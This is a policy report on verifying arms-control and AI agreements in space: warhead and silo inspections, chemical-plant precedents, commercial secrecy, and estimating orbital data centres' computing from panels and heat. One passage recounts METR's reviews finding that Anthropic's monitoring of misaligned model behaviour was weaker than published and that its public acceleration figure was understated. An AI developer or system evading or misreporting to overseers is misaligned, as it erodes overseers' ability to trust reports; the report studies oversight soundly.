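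Both sides have to trust the inspection device. The host fears that it contains a hidden memory or transmitter, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged its indicator light. The host needs what Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, calls "demonstrable control", meaning that the inspected state can confirm what a device collects. But the inspecting government may have to reveal secrets about how its sensor works to prove that the sensor collects nothing extra.

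Zero-knowledge measurement confirms that two objects are the same without recording or revealing their secret details. In one design, physicists would shine neutrons through a warhead onto a grid of detectors that the host has secretly preloaded with counts. The host chooses the preload so that a genuine warhead would bring every point on the grid to 1,000 counts. If the warhead would add 300 at some point, for example, the host preloads 700 there. The inspector sees a flat pattern if the warhead matches and an uneven one if it does not. The inspector chooses at random which preloaded grid goes with which object, so a host that cheats on the preloading risks exposure.

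This would suit a large constellation better than a spy satellite. Inspectors could compare each new copy of a mass-produced satellite with one that everybody had agreed was harmless. A one-off reconnaissance satellite has no approved copy to compare it with, and its owner would have to open it to inspection to create one. Porteous nevertheless wants future inspection rules for space to borrow from zero-knowledge methods. Researchers have developed both kinds of filter for warheads, but no treaty has relied on either to verify a warhead.

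Negotiators have more experience with limits on inspectors. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go, and the INF Treaty ended its inspections after a set period. Managed access, in which the host covers equipment or closes rooms, is a similar limit, best known from chemical plants. Such limits failed in Iraq, where UN inspectors were supposed to report only on weapons but governments could use them for other purposes. Coe and Vaynman conclude that a neutral inspectorate solves the problem only if both sides believe that it will report violations and that no spy agency has infiltrated it.

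### Proving compliance without a treaty

A state can also demonstrate its own compliance, which Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a UNIDIR study, call "demonstrative verification". The state announces a commitment, publishes a procedure for proving it, and relies on commercial satellites and other public tools that rivals can use without its help. There are loose precedents. The United States and Russia promised in 1991 and 1992 to remove nuclear weapons from their surface ships. Because American military planning is open, outsiders are confident that the United States did so, but they are less sure about Russia. France invited observers to see the dismantling of its plants for making bomb material.

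The most detailed proposal concerns a state with 300 missile silos that promises to keep at least 200 of them empty:

1. It publishes a list of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a secret list of 200 empty ones and adds a random number to each entry.
3. It puts each entry through a hash function, which turns it into a code that nobody can practically reverse, and publishes the codes. It can no longer change the list unnoticed.
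4. Every six months a public source of random numbers picks two codes. The state reveals both entries, and anyone can check that they produce the published codes.
5. A further random number picks one of the two silos, and the state opens it for satellites to photograph. Missiles need a controlled environment, so a cover left open for a long time is itself evidence.

If the state secretly kept 150 missiles and filled its list with 50 loaded silos, each demonstration would have a one-in-four chance of picking a loaded silo. Four demonstrations would expose the deception about 68 per cent of the time. But the state could instead list 50 of its empty silos twice, and drawing two entries would reveal a repeat only about once in 400 demonstrations. Patton and Podvig acknowledge that this chance is small. It would improve if the state had to keep the same list, because observers could compare entries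 over the years. After ten years, they would have about a four-in-five chance of finding a repeat.

Patton and Podvig would choose the silo a day ahead, but they estimate that crews need several hours to remove the warheads and several more to remove the missile. A few hours' notice would be safer. The codes in their worked example are also too short for real use, because a computer could find a random number that makes a different silo fit the same code.

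Patton and Podvig propose two measures for satellites. A state would declare that a satellite is not meant to threaten others, perhaps with pictures or a diagram, and would publish the satellite's orbit. Planet and Starlink already publish their satellites' orbits. Accurate orbital data would help because trackers can lose a high satellite for hours or days after it manoeuvres, and independent observers could check the data. The declaration is much weaker because, as Patton and Podvig concede, its accuracy is "virtually impossible to verify". They regard a willingness to describe a satellite as a fairly strong sign that it is harmless, but a government with something to hide could also publish a picture.

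They doubt that inspection before launch would do better. A jammer can pass for a powerful communications payload, and a craft built to ram others can pass for an inspector satellite. These objections apply less to nuclear warheads, which have a distinctive signature.

The study outlines field experiments for all its proposals but reports no results. In the closest recent test of a one-sided demonstration, in January 2019, Russia showed foreign military attachés the missile that the United States said broke the INF Treaty, but the treaty still collapsed that year. An open silo can convince a sceptic because it is visibly empty, but showing the outside of a missile or a diagram of a satellite does not settle the disputed question.

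### When better analysis is better spying

Daley, who writes about AI agreements, thinks new technology only partly favours agreement. Better tools could let states verify more with less access, but the same analysis that finds a violation can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless when a state handed it over. He imagines the United States and China declaring large AI training runs to each other and backing the declarations with attestation, tamper-evident records that chips produce of what they have run. A series of these records could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with data on power consumption, satellite images and hiring, they might show how fast a country could mobilise its computers. Each side also has to consider what future software will find in records its rival has already stored.

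He describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears such inferences releases less data, leaving its rival less sure of compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more proof, which requires more access and increases the original fear. A stronger monitoring tool can therefore make agreement harder.

The effect of better monitoring technology on agreements depends on where the data come from. Vaynman (2021) points out that a state gives up nothing extra when its rival improves sensors that work from outside, because the rival would use them with or without a treaty. Better telescopes should therefore make agreements on visible objects easier. Better monitoring threatens agreements that depend on data the inspected state supplies, as rules on software or cells would. Better technology for hiding things would also make agreements harder, because states would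 need more access to be reassured.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". A monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Before anyone relied on the system, a technical body would test how much information leaks when analysts repeatedly query it or combine its answers with other sources. He cites work that measured and reduced such leakage in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven against a hostile state. No safeguard inside the system can restrict what intelligence agencies deduce from data they gather elsewhere.

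He also wants rivals to test systems together before they negotiate, as scientists did for two decades before the treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing, which should be feasible for software but harder for instruments that have to fly in space.

### Whether the 1962 objection still holds

The United States no longer hides that it has spy satellites, and Porteous thinks this removes some of the original concern. Reconnaissance satellites also make up a much smaller share of what goes into orbit than they did in the early 1960s. Most satellites today are commercial, and many are copies of one another.

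The remaining secrets still matter to the states that keep them. The United States and China fly uncrewed spaceplanes and reveal little about what they carry. American missile-defence plans include interceptors in orbit. Article IV would allow these if they carried no nuclear warheads, but an inspector looking for warheads might see the interceptors in detail. Negotiators could exempt a small class of secret satellites, but a state that wanted to hide a warhead would then put it on one of them.

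Commercial satellites have also become more sensitive. Huber notes that Starlink became a battlefield communications link in Ukraine and that Chinese analysts regard it as a military system. An inspector who learned how well one Starlink satellite resists radiation or jamming would also learn how vulnerable thousands of others are.

The secrecy objection has weakened most for inspections that look for warheads from outside a satellite, because a neutron count reveals much less than a look at the payload. If Danagoulian's and Huber's instruments work as calculated, they would also answer the committee's other doubt, that nobody could find a warhead in orbit. Opening a secret satellite before launch would still expose nearly as much as it would have in 1962. A rule on AI would raise the secrecy problem again, even for satellites whose hardware is not secret. The owner of an imaging satellite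 might accept a neutron detector nearby but refuse to release a record of what the satellite's chips had run, because the record could show which targets its software looks for.

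## Commercial confidentiality: inspecting companies

Companies own most of the satellites in orbit, so an agency inspecting spacecraft would usually be asking to see a company's secrets. The owner would worry about those secrets reaching competitors as well as foreign militaries, and the law treats these two risks differently.

### Trade secrets and state secrets

Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, a company's information is protected as a trade secret if it is not generally known, if it has commercial value for that reason, and if the company has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The company can sue someone who steals or leaks the information, but usually not a rival who works out the same thing independently. Governments decide what to classify as state secrets and can imprison people who disclose them.

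Leaks also harm companies and governments differently. A company that loses a trade secret loses sales, and a court can estimate the loss and award damages. But no payment can make up for a government's loss if an enemy learns how to blind its reconnaissance satellite. A company might therefore accept inspection if somebody promised to compensate it for leaks, whereas a government probably would not.

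The same fact about a Starlink satellite can be both a commercial and a military secret. SpaceX sells internet access to households, airlines and ships. It also sells service to the US military, and since 2022 it has marketed a government version called Starshield. A rival operator would like to know how a Starlink satellite resists jamming, and so would an army that wants to jam it. US export controls restrict what American companies may tell foreigners about spacecraft technology, so an inspector would need the consent of both SpaceX and the US government.

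Ownership of a company and the data it processes can be even less clear. *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) says that state-backed funds from the Gulf reportedly bought $15 billion to $17 billion of the shares in SpaceX's $85 billion stock market flotation. It also argues that no legal framework settles who owns data that satellites process in orbit. Inspecting a satellite that stores customers' files could expose the secrets of people who never agreed to the inspection.

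### From the agency to the company

A verification agency would have no direct authority over a company. States would join the agency, accept its rules, and write them into the licences through which they authorise private activities under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty. To see a company's records, an inspector would ask the government, which would order the company to produce them. This works only if the government knows what its companies are doing and is willing to act.

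In 2017 Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite radio in the United States, for permission to fly four communications satellites called SpaceBEEs, each a quarter of the size of a standard one-unit CubeSat. According to Gizmodo, the FCC rejected the application, objecting that the US tracking network could not routinely detect anything so small. Weeks later, in January 2018, an Indian rocket put the four satellites into orbit. Fortune (2018) called Swarm the first company to launch satellites without authorisation from any government regulator.

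Swarm admitted the launch only after the FCC had discovered it, according to the FCC order that closed the case. By March the dispute was in the press. During the investigation Swarm also admitted to unauthorised radio tests with weather balloons and ground equipment. In December 2018 it agreed to pay $900,000, follow a five-year compliance plan and, as GeekWire reported, file reports before its launches for three years.

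The fine was $225,000 per satellite. TechSpot reported that FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly said it was probably too small to deter anyone, though he thought the bad press might. Three redesigned SpaceBEEs had already launched with the FCC's approval that same month. SpaceX bought Swarm in 2021.

Swarm could not escape its regulator by using a foreign rocket, because it was an American company and needed an American licence to communicate with its satellites. But the violation was easy to prove, because the FCC knew from its own files that it had refused permission. If Swarm had obtained a licence and then put something undeclared inside a satellite, the FCC would have found nothing wrong in its files.

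A company can also look for a more accommodating government before it applies for a licence. Around 1990 Tonga claimed 16 positions in geostationary orbit, far more than it could use, and leased out some of those it obtained. In 2021 Rwanda notified the UN's telecommunications agency of plans for more than 300,000 satellites, in connection with the start-up E-Space. These cases concern radio frequencies and orbital positions, but companies would probably be at least as selective about a licence that required inspections.

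Competition between regulators can also lead strict ones to loosen their rules. Silverstein describes how the United States wrote tight licensing rules for commercial imaging satellites when American companies led the market, then relaxed them as foreign firms caught up. He expects uneven rules on tracking companies to produce "regulatory forum shopping".

Launch providers offer one way to close this gap, since far fewer countries can launch satellites than can license them. Members of the agency could forbid their launch companies to carry any payload without a licence from a member state. A company that wanted to avoid inspection would then have to find both a lenient regulator and a launch company from a country outside the agency. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts similar pressure on outsiders by barring its members, since 2000, from trading certain chemicals with countries that have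 not joined.

### How inspectors visit chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, is the best precedent for inspecting private companies because many chemicals used to make weapons also have ordinary industrial uses. Each member must use criminal law to apply the ban on chemical weapons to its people and companies. It must also set up a national authority to deal with the treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

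Companies tell their national authority which chemicals they make, use or trade above certain amounts, and the government passes the declarations on. The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and closely related chemicals, which have hardly any peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. The rules for ordinary industry depend on how useful a chemical would be to a weapon-maker.

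| Chemicals | Example | Declare above (tonnes a year) | Inspections possible above (tonnes a year) | Minimum notice | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 (less for a few very toxic ones) | 10 (less for the same few) | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics and once a battlefield gas | 30 | 200 | 120 hours | 24 hours |
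| Other organic chemicals | Most bulk products | 200 (30 for some types) | 200 | 120 hours | 24 hours |

During a routine inspection, the team checks that the plant matches its declaration and that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. If they take a sample, they can run their instrument in a "blinded" mode, an information barrier in which the software reports only chemicals relevant to the treaty and hides the rest of the recipe.

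Managed access protects what inspectors might see or overhear. In its rules for short-notice inspections, the convention lists measures that the host may take:

- removing sensitive papers from offices;
- covering displays, stores and equipment;
- logging off computers;
- limiting sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present;
- letting inspectors choose a set share of the buildings at random;
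- in exceptional cases, admitting only certain inspectors to a room.

If the host gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion by other means.

The treaty has a separate annex on confidentiality. The OPCW classifies the information it receives from companies and governments, and staff may see only what their work requires. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. If a staff member breaks the rules, the director-general can lift their immunity so that a national court can try the case. But the annex also states that the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable process would have to seek damages elsewhere. This weakens the argument that trade secrets are easier to inspect because money can repair the harm.

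No company has publicly reported losing a trade secret through one of these inspections, though a firm that had lost one might not disclose it. The OPCW has had other security problems. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught four Russian intelligence officers near its headquarters with equipment for hacking its Wi-Fi network. In 2019 internal documents leaked from its investigation of an alleged chlorine attack in Douma, Syria, and the OPCW blamed two former inspectors. Neither case involved industrial data, but a space agency would also have to prepare for hackers and disaffected staff.

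### Routine visits and the challenge that never came

In 2019, the last year before the pandemic interrupted travel, the OPCW carried out 241 inspections at industrial and related sites, including 169 at plants making unscheduled organic chemicals. More than 4,000 such plants were open to inspection, so at that rate the average plant would wait about 25 years for a visit. If five of the 4,000 were breaking the rules, inspectors who chose plants at random and recognised every offender they visited would have about a 19 per cent chance of catching at least one in a given year. The OPCW does not choose purely at random, which should improve the odds.

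Any treaty member with a specific suspicion about another can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in that member's territory, including at a private company. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The suspected state gets as little as 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival and then has up to 108 hours to let them inside the perimeter. They may stay for 84 hours.

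No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. Accusing a government is a serious diplomatic step, and a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and might clear a guilty state. Members have preferred written questions, as when Britain and more than 40 other countries questioned Russia in October 2021 about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, but managed access has not been tested in a dispute between hostile governments.

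The deadline would also work better for inspecting chemical plants than some space technologies. A company would struggle to clean every trace of a nerve agent from a plant in four and a half days, but it could delete a program from a satellite in minutes.

The 1998 US law putting the treaty into effect lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate required, as a condition of ratification, that no samples leave the country for analysis. These exceptions protect state secrets, but they would also apply to a private company's plant, and a similar clause in a space agreement could exempt Starlink from inspection.

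### When a reviewer sees more than the public

The OPCW publishes totals and keeps its findings on individual plants confidential. Outside reviewers of AI companies have instead published a verdict while part of the evidence stays secret. The best-documented cases involve METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, with some passages redacted. METR read a fuller version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with the company that there was little risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developer's intentions. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they considered the report far from adequate for confidently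 ruling the problem out. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

METR's next assessment was much more heavily redacted. Over eleven weeks, its staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose whether there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. According to Bot Mutiny's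 *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress.

Outsiders learn from such reviews that people with access reached a certain verdict and, in the October case, that the hidden evidence made the monitoring look worse. This is much more useful than a note that a company removed some passages. But outsiders cannot tell how much worse the monitoring looked, or whether another reviewer would have drawn the same conclusion from the same examples.

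Outsiders also cannot be sure that the reviewer saw everything relevant. Bot Mutiny reports that during the longer assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It took no payment, but one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

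If an agency had a treaty right of access, a company could not cancel an inspection by changing its mind. The agency would still have to watch for conflicts of interest, because the people best qualified to inspect satellites or AI systems are often people the companies want to hire. It could also copy METR's disclosure rule by stating, with each public finding, what kind of evidence it withheld, at whose request, and whether that evidence made the finding more or less favourable.

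### Companies as verifiers

Companies would also supply evidence to an agency. In *A Security Regime for Outer Space*, which draws lessons from 56 arms control agreements, West and Doucet (2022) count private firms and civil society among the key resources for checking compliance. Silverstein is more cautious and notes that third parties have rarely helped verify compliance with arms control treaties, so there is little experience of managing them.

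Governments are among the largest buyers of tracking data and satellite images, and they have used their purchases to limit who else can get them. In October 2001, as the United States began bombing Afghanistan, the Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to pictures of the country taken by Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial imaging satellite. The agency paid the satellite's owner, Space Imaging, about $1.9 million a month for about two months. The government already had legal power to restrict the company's pictures during a crisis, but buying them had the same effect without a formal order that anyone could challenge.

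In March 2025 the imaging company Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukraine's access to images supplied through an American programme. Washington was pressing Kyiv to negotiate with Russia, and it restored access within days. Other customers could still buy the images, but Ukraine lost access because it relied on a US government contract.

Governments can also restrict the sale of sharp images by law. From 1997 the United States barred American companies from selling pictures of Israel sharper than those available from foreign firms. In practice this meant a limit of two metres, so smaller objects would not show up clearly. The United States lowered the limit to 40 centimetres in 2020, after foreign companies began selling sharper pictures.

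An agency that relied on companies for data could lose access to it when a powerful government most wanted to hide something. It could reduce this risk by buying from companies in rival countries. Silverstein points out that a company has little reason to hold back data for the sake of states that will never be its customers. An American firm would probably publish more freely about Chinese satellites than about American ones, and a Chinese firm would probably do the opposite, so an agency that bought from both would have fewer gaps. The agency could also sign contracts in advance that guaranteed access to archived data during a dispute, although a government could still override them by law.

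### Is confidentiality a pretext?

Companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate the danger of inspection, since an inspector may discover something embarrassing. The Anthropic case offers some support for this suspicion. Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. If a rule had required action at a factor of two, readers of the public report would have thought the company was safely below the line, when the private version showed that it might already have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that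 the models had passed the company's own early-warning threshold.

There is also a reasonable case for the secrecy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would hurt the company commercially and risk giving others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. Details of algorithmic progress and bottlenecks probably would help a competitor. A company that wanted only to hide bad news would also have had little reason to show METR the private report or let it disclose that there were redactions. But this does not explain why the one-sided wording about the factor of two had to stay in the public version, since a more accurate sentence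 would have revealed no technical secret.

The chemical industry's record suggests that companies with valuable secrets can accept inspectors. The main American trade association helped negotiators design the inspection system for the Chemical Weapons Convention and urged the Senate to ratify the treaty in 1997. It had a commercial reason, since it estimated that trade restrictions could cost American companies as much as $600 million a year if the United States stayed out. Drug companies resisted the inspections proposed in the failed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The two industries probably differed partly because of fear of leaks and partly because of what each stood to lose by refusing.

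The convention's rule on alternative means can be used to test whether a company's objection is genuine. Suppose an agency suspected that one satellite in a large constellation carried an undeclared payload, and the company refused to open it. Inspectors could ask to weigh the satellite before launch and compare it with an approved copy, with the design hidden from view. This would miss a payload that replaced something of equal weight, and the weight itself might be slightly sensitive. But a company that refused even this could not plausibly claim to be protecting a design. If the company agreed but its government forbade the weighing, the agency would at least know that the obstacle was a state secret.

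## Artificial intelligence: what could be checked about computing in orbit

A satellite full of AI chips looks much the same from outside whether it is answering customers' questions, training a new model or choosing targets for an army. What an agency could check depends on the rule. If states limited the computing power that anyone operates in orbit, inspectors would look for chips, solar panels and heat. If states set a standard for the AI models that run there, such as passing a safety test, inspectors would need proof of which software a satellite is running. If states required a person to approve certain actions of autonomous spacecraft, inspectors would need a trustworthy record of who decided what, and when.

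### Orbital data centres so far

Nobody has yet put anything in orbit that compares with a data centre on the ground. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a 60-kilogram satellite in November 2025 with five Nvidia chips. One was an H100, a chip that companies on the ground use by the thousand to train AI. Within weeks Starcloud announced that it had trained a language model on the complete works of Shakespeare, according to Observer's *Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center* (2026). In March 2026 Kepler Communications began running software across 40 much smaller Nvidia modules on ten satellites, as SmallSat News (2026) reported. Google launched four of its own AI chips on 1 October. They can run for only about 15 minutes before they shut down to cool, according to Scripps News' *Could AI data centers run in space?*

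SpaceX's plans are far larger. On 25 November 2026 the FCC approved its request to launch up to one million satellites, which the company calls Starmind. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) reports that this is the first orbital data centre the FCC has authorised, and that an application from Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, is still pending. A week later Nvidia presented the computer for these satellites, Kyber Galaxy. It weighs about half a tonne, and Mediasat's *Nvidia unveils supercomputer for orbital data centers* (2026) reports that it matches one of Nvidia's current ground-based server racks in a third of the space.

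| Project | First launch | Chips per satellite | Power per satellite | Planned size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | November 2025 | 5 on the first satellite | 200 kW (planned) | Up to 88,000 satellites |
| Google's Suncatcher | October 2026 | 4 on the test satellite | About 1 kW (test satellite) | Clusters of 81 satellites |
| SpaceX's Starmind | Expected in 2027 | 72 (planned) | 250 kW (planned) | Up to 1 million satellites |

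Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, has said that the company's first data-centre satellites could fly in the third quarter of 2027, but its stock market filing in May gave 2028 as the earliest date, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. The licence allows much more time. It requires the first satellite by November 2033 and the whole constellation by November 2040, as Neenan (2026) reports in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*.

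There are good reasons to doubt that anyone will build on this scale soon. Google thinks computing in orbit could become feasible around 2035, but only if launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram. The Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?* puts current prices at $1,500 to $2,900. One financial analyst forecast that SpaceX could have 5 gigawatts in orbit by 2028, which would take 20,000 Starmind satellites. At four tonnes each, the maximum that US regulators allow, the satellites would weigh 80,000 tonnes and need more than 500 flights of the Starship rocket carrying 150 tonnes each. Starship reached orbit in late September 2026, but an engine shutdown cut the mission from ten hours to three, according to Asianet Newsable's *Stocktwits Space Race Weekly*. Musk was only "cautiously optimistic" that each satellite's computer could average 250 kilowatts.

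Amazon's satellite business, the operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX a licence for its data center satellites. Their objections concerned collisions and failed disposal, not what the satellites would compute, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

### Estimating computing power from sunlight and heat

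A satellite's chips normally run on electricity from solar panels, and nearly all of that energy leaves as heat through radiators. An observer who knows the area of the panels can therefore calculate the most computing the satellite could do.

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. Panels that convert 30 per cent of it produce about 408 watts per square metre, so a satellite that uses 1 megawatt needs some 2,450 square metres of panels, about a third of a football pitch. The radiator has to get rid of the same megawatt. A flat radiator that glows from both sides sheds

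P/A = 2εσT⁴,

where ε is the emissivity (how well the surface radiates, at most 1), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10^−8, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At an emissivity of 0.9 and 330 K, or 57 °C, this comes to about 1,210 watts per square metre, and 1 megawatt needs some 830 square metres. Real radiators have to be somewhat larger, because they also absorb heat from the Sun and the Earth.

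At SpaceX's figures of 72 chips and 250 kilowatts, the megawatt would power 288 chips. Each chip's speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic and on how well the program keeps it busy. If each chip performs 5 × 10^15 useful operations a second, about five times the peak speed of Starcloud's H100 at the 16-bit precision common in training, the satellite performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations a second and reaches 10^25 operations in 80 days. It would take 200 days at 2 × 10^15 operations a second per chip, and 40 days at 10^16.

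The strongest AI systems of 2024 took about 10^25 operations to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). The same hardware would take ten times as long to reach a limit of 10^26, giving inspectors that much more time. Starcloud's H100 would need more than 300 years on its own to reach 10^25, so the satellites now in orbit cannot show whether such a limit could be verified.

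An outside observer could overestimate how many chips a Starmind satellite carries. Naked Science's *SpaceX рассказала, как будут устроены ее дата-центры на орбите* reports that SpaceX will use silicon solar cells that yield 250 watts per square metre, so each satellite needs 1,000 square metres of them. An observer who assumed 30 per cent efficiency would estimate 408 kilowatts and about 118 chips, when the satellite would have 250 kilowatts and 72 chips. For a verifier, this error is on the safe side because it overstates the satellite's capacity.

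A rough outline of the satellite is much less useful. ETN's *Muskin hullussa visiossa AI-datakeskukset kommunikoivat 10 terabitin laserlinkeillä* gives the satellite's planned dimensions as 75 by 30 metres. Treating that whole rectangle as solar panel would raise the power estimate to about 920 kilowatts, nearly four times too high. The image has to be sharp enough to distinguish panels from radiators. The design also keeps changing. In June the planned satellite was 70 metres wide and 20 tall, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026).

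Estimating a satellite's power from the area of its radiators can give too low a figure, which is the dangerous kind of error. Musk has mentioned a working temperature of 97 °C, at which a square metre of radiator sheds about 1,900 watts, rather than the 1,210 it would shed at a cooler temperature. An observer who assumed the cooler temperature would underestimate the satellite's power by more than a third. An infrared camera in orbit could correct this by measuring the temperature. Radiators are still worth measuring because a satellite with a hidden nuclear reactor could do without large solar panels but would still have to shed its heat.

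### What the estimate leaves out

A satellite's solar panel area gives only an upper bound on its computing, since a communications satellite, for example, may spend much of its power on antennas. Two identical satellites may also run entirely different programs. Because chips improve, a limit set in square metres of panel would permit more computing every year unless the parties kept revising it.

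A bigger gap is that the estimate covers only one satellite. SpaceX plans to fly Starmind satellites close together in groups of about ten, with roughly 10 terabits a second of capacity between them. Such a group would have 720 chips and, on the same assumptions, reach 10^25 operations in about 32 days. A firm could also do a tenth of a training run in orbit and the rest in an ordinary data centre, and an outside observer would see no difference.

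The links between satellites offer a partial clue to whether they are training a model together. Chips that share a training run normally exchange updates constantly. For a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, a full update is 8 terabits, which takes 0.8 seconds to send at 10 terabits a second. Starcloud has ordered laser terminals that carry 25 gigabits a second over distances of up to 4,000 kilometres, and at that speed the same update would take more than five minutes. Fast training is therefore easier on satellites that fly close together. Tracking networks can detect such a formation but not the traffic within it, because a laser beam is too narrow for an outsider to intercept easily. The clue is weaker for newer training methods, which exchange updates much less often. If a group of satellites exchanged updates only once an hour, sending them over the slower link would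 take less than a tenth of the time.

### Which verification methods survive launch

Researchers have proposed many ways to check agreements on AI, mostly with large data centres in mind. Wasil and colleagues describe ten and sort them by how much cooperation they need:

- Without the suspect's consent, a state can use remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
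- With access, inspectors can visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
- With rules on the hardware itself, chips can report their own location or raise an alarm when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, works backwards from three things a government might want to know: where the chips are, whether anyone is using them for a large training run, and whether a safety test examined the right model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation working paper, groups the methods into six largely independent layers. One layer is security features inside the chips. Two are devices attached to the chips, one type tapping the network and the other measuring things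 such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

The table applies the main methods to a satellite. The last column is inference, since no agreement uses any of them in orbit.

| Method | Data centre on the ground | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Watching power and heat from outside | An owner can bury the building or pump its heat into a lake | Panels and radiators stay in view |
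| Metering electricity | Grid records, or a meter at the gate | Needs a meter on board before launch |
| Registering chips | Inspectors can recount at any time | One count before launch, but adding chips later requires a docking that trackers could see |
| Sealed monitoring devices | Inspectors can fit and repair them later | Only before launch, and without repairs |
| Attestation and logs | Work over a network | Work over a radio or laser link |
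| Re-running a sample of the work | In a computing centre that both sides trust | The same, on the ground |
| Inspectors on site | Possible | Not possible in practice |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | The staff are on Earth | The staff are still on Earth |

Losing the inspectors matters because many of the technical methods are unfinished. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access to a data centre can often substitute for them. Inspectors could count chips and install security cameras now, whereas most of the other mechanisms need years of research. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip-based and device-based layers until there is substantial progress. An agency could begin with cameras and visits on the ground and add better tools later, but for a satellite it would have to get the tools right before launch.

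### Registration and seals

Chip registration is the verification method that transfers best from the ground to orbit. Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than hunt for secret data centres, since few factories can make the most advanced chips. An inspector could record each chip's serial number at the factory, check it again when technicians install the chip in a satellite, and watch the satellite until it launches. Chips in a data centre on the ground have to be recounted continually because a truck can deliver more overnight.

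The agency could then fit a sealed device beside the chips. In one family of designs, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a secure processor watches the AI chip, saves snapshots of its memory and controls which other chips it can talk to. An enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could develop one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

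Launch or radiation could accidentally trigger a seal designed to destroy chips when it detects tampering. Google's satellite faced loads of up to ten times the force of gravity during launch, so a seal that treated violent shaking as tampering would destroy the chips before they reached orbit. Radiation also flips bits in electronics. Google exposed its chips to five years' worth of radiation and found that a restart usually cleared the errors, but a restart could not restore a chip destroyed by a false alarm, and the owner could not send a technician. Owners would press for less sensitive seals, which are easier to defeat. However, an owner who wanted to break a seal in orbit would have to do it by remote command or with a robot.

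Nobody can retrofit a satellite that is already in orbit, so if Starmind launches begin in 2027 without such devices, a later agreement would have to exempt those satellites or wait for them to burn up.

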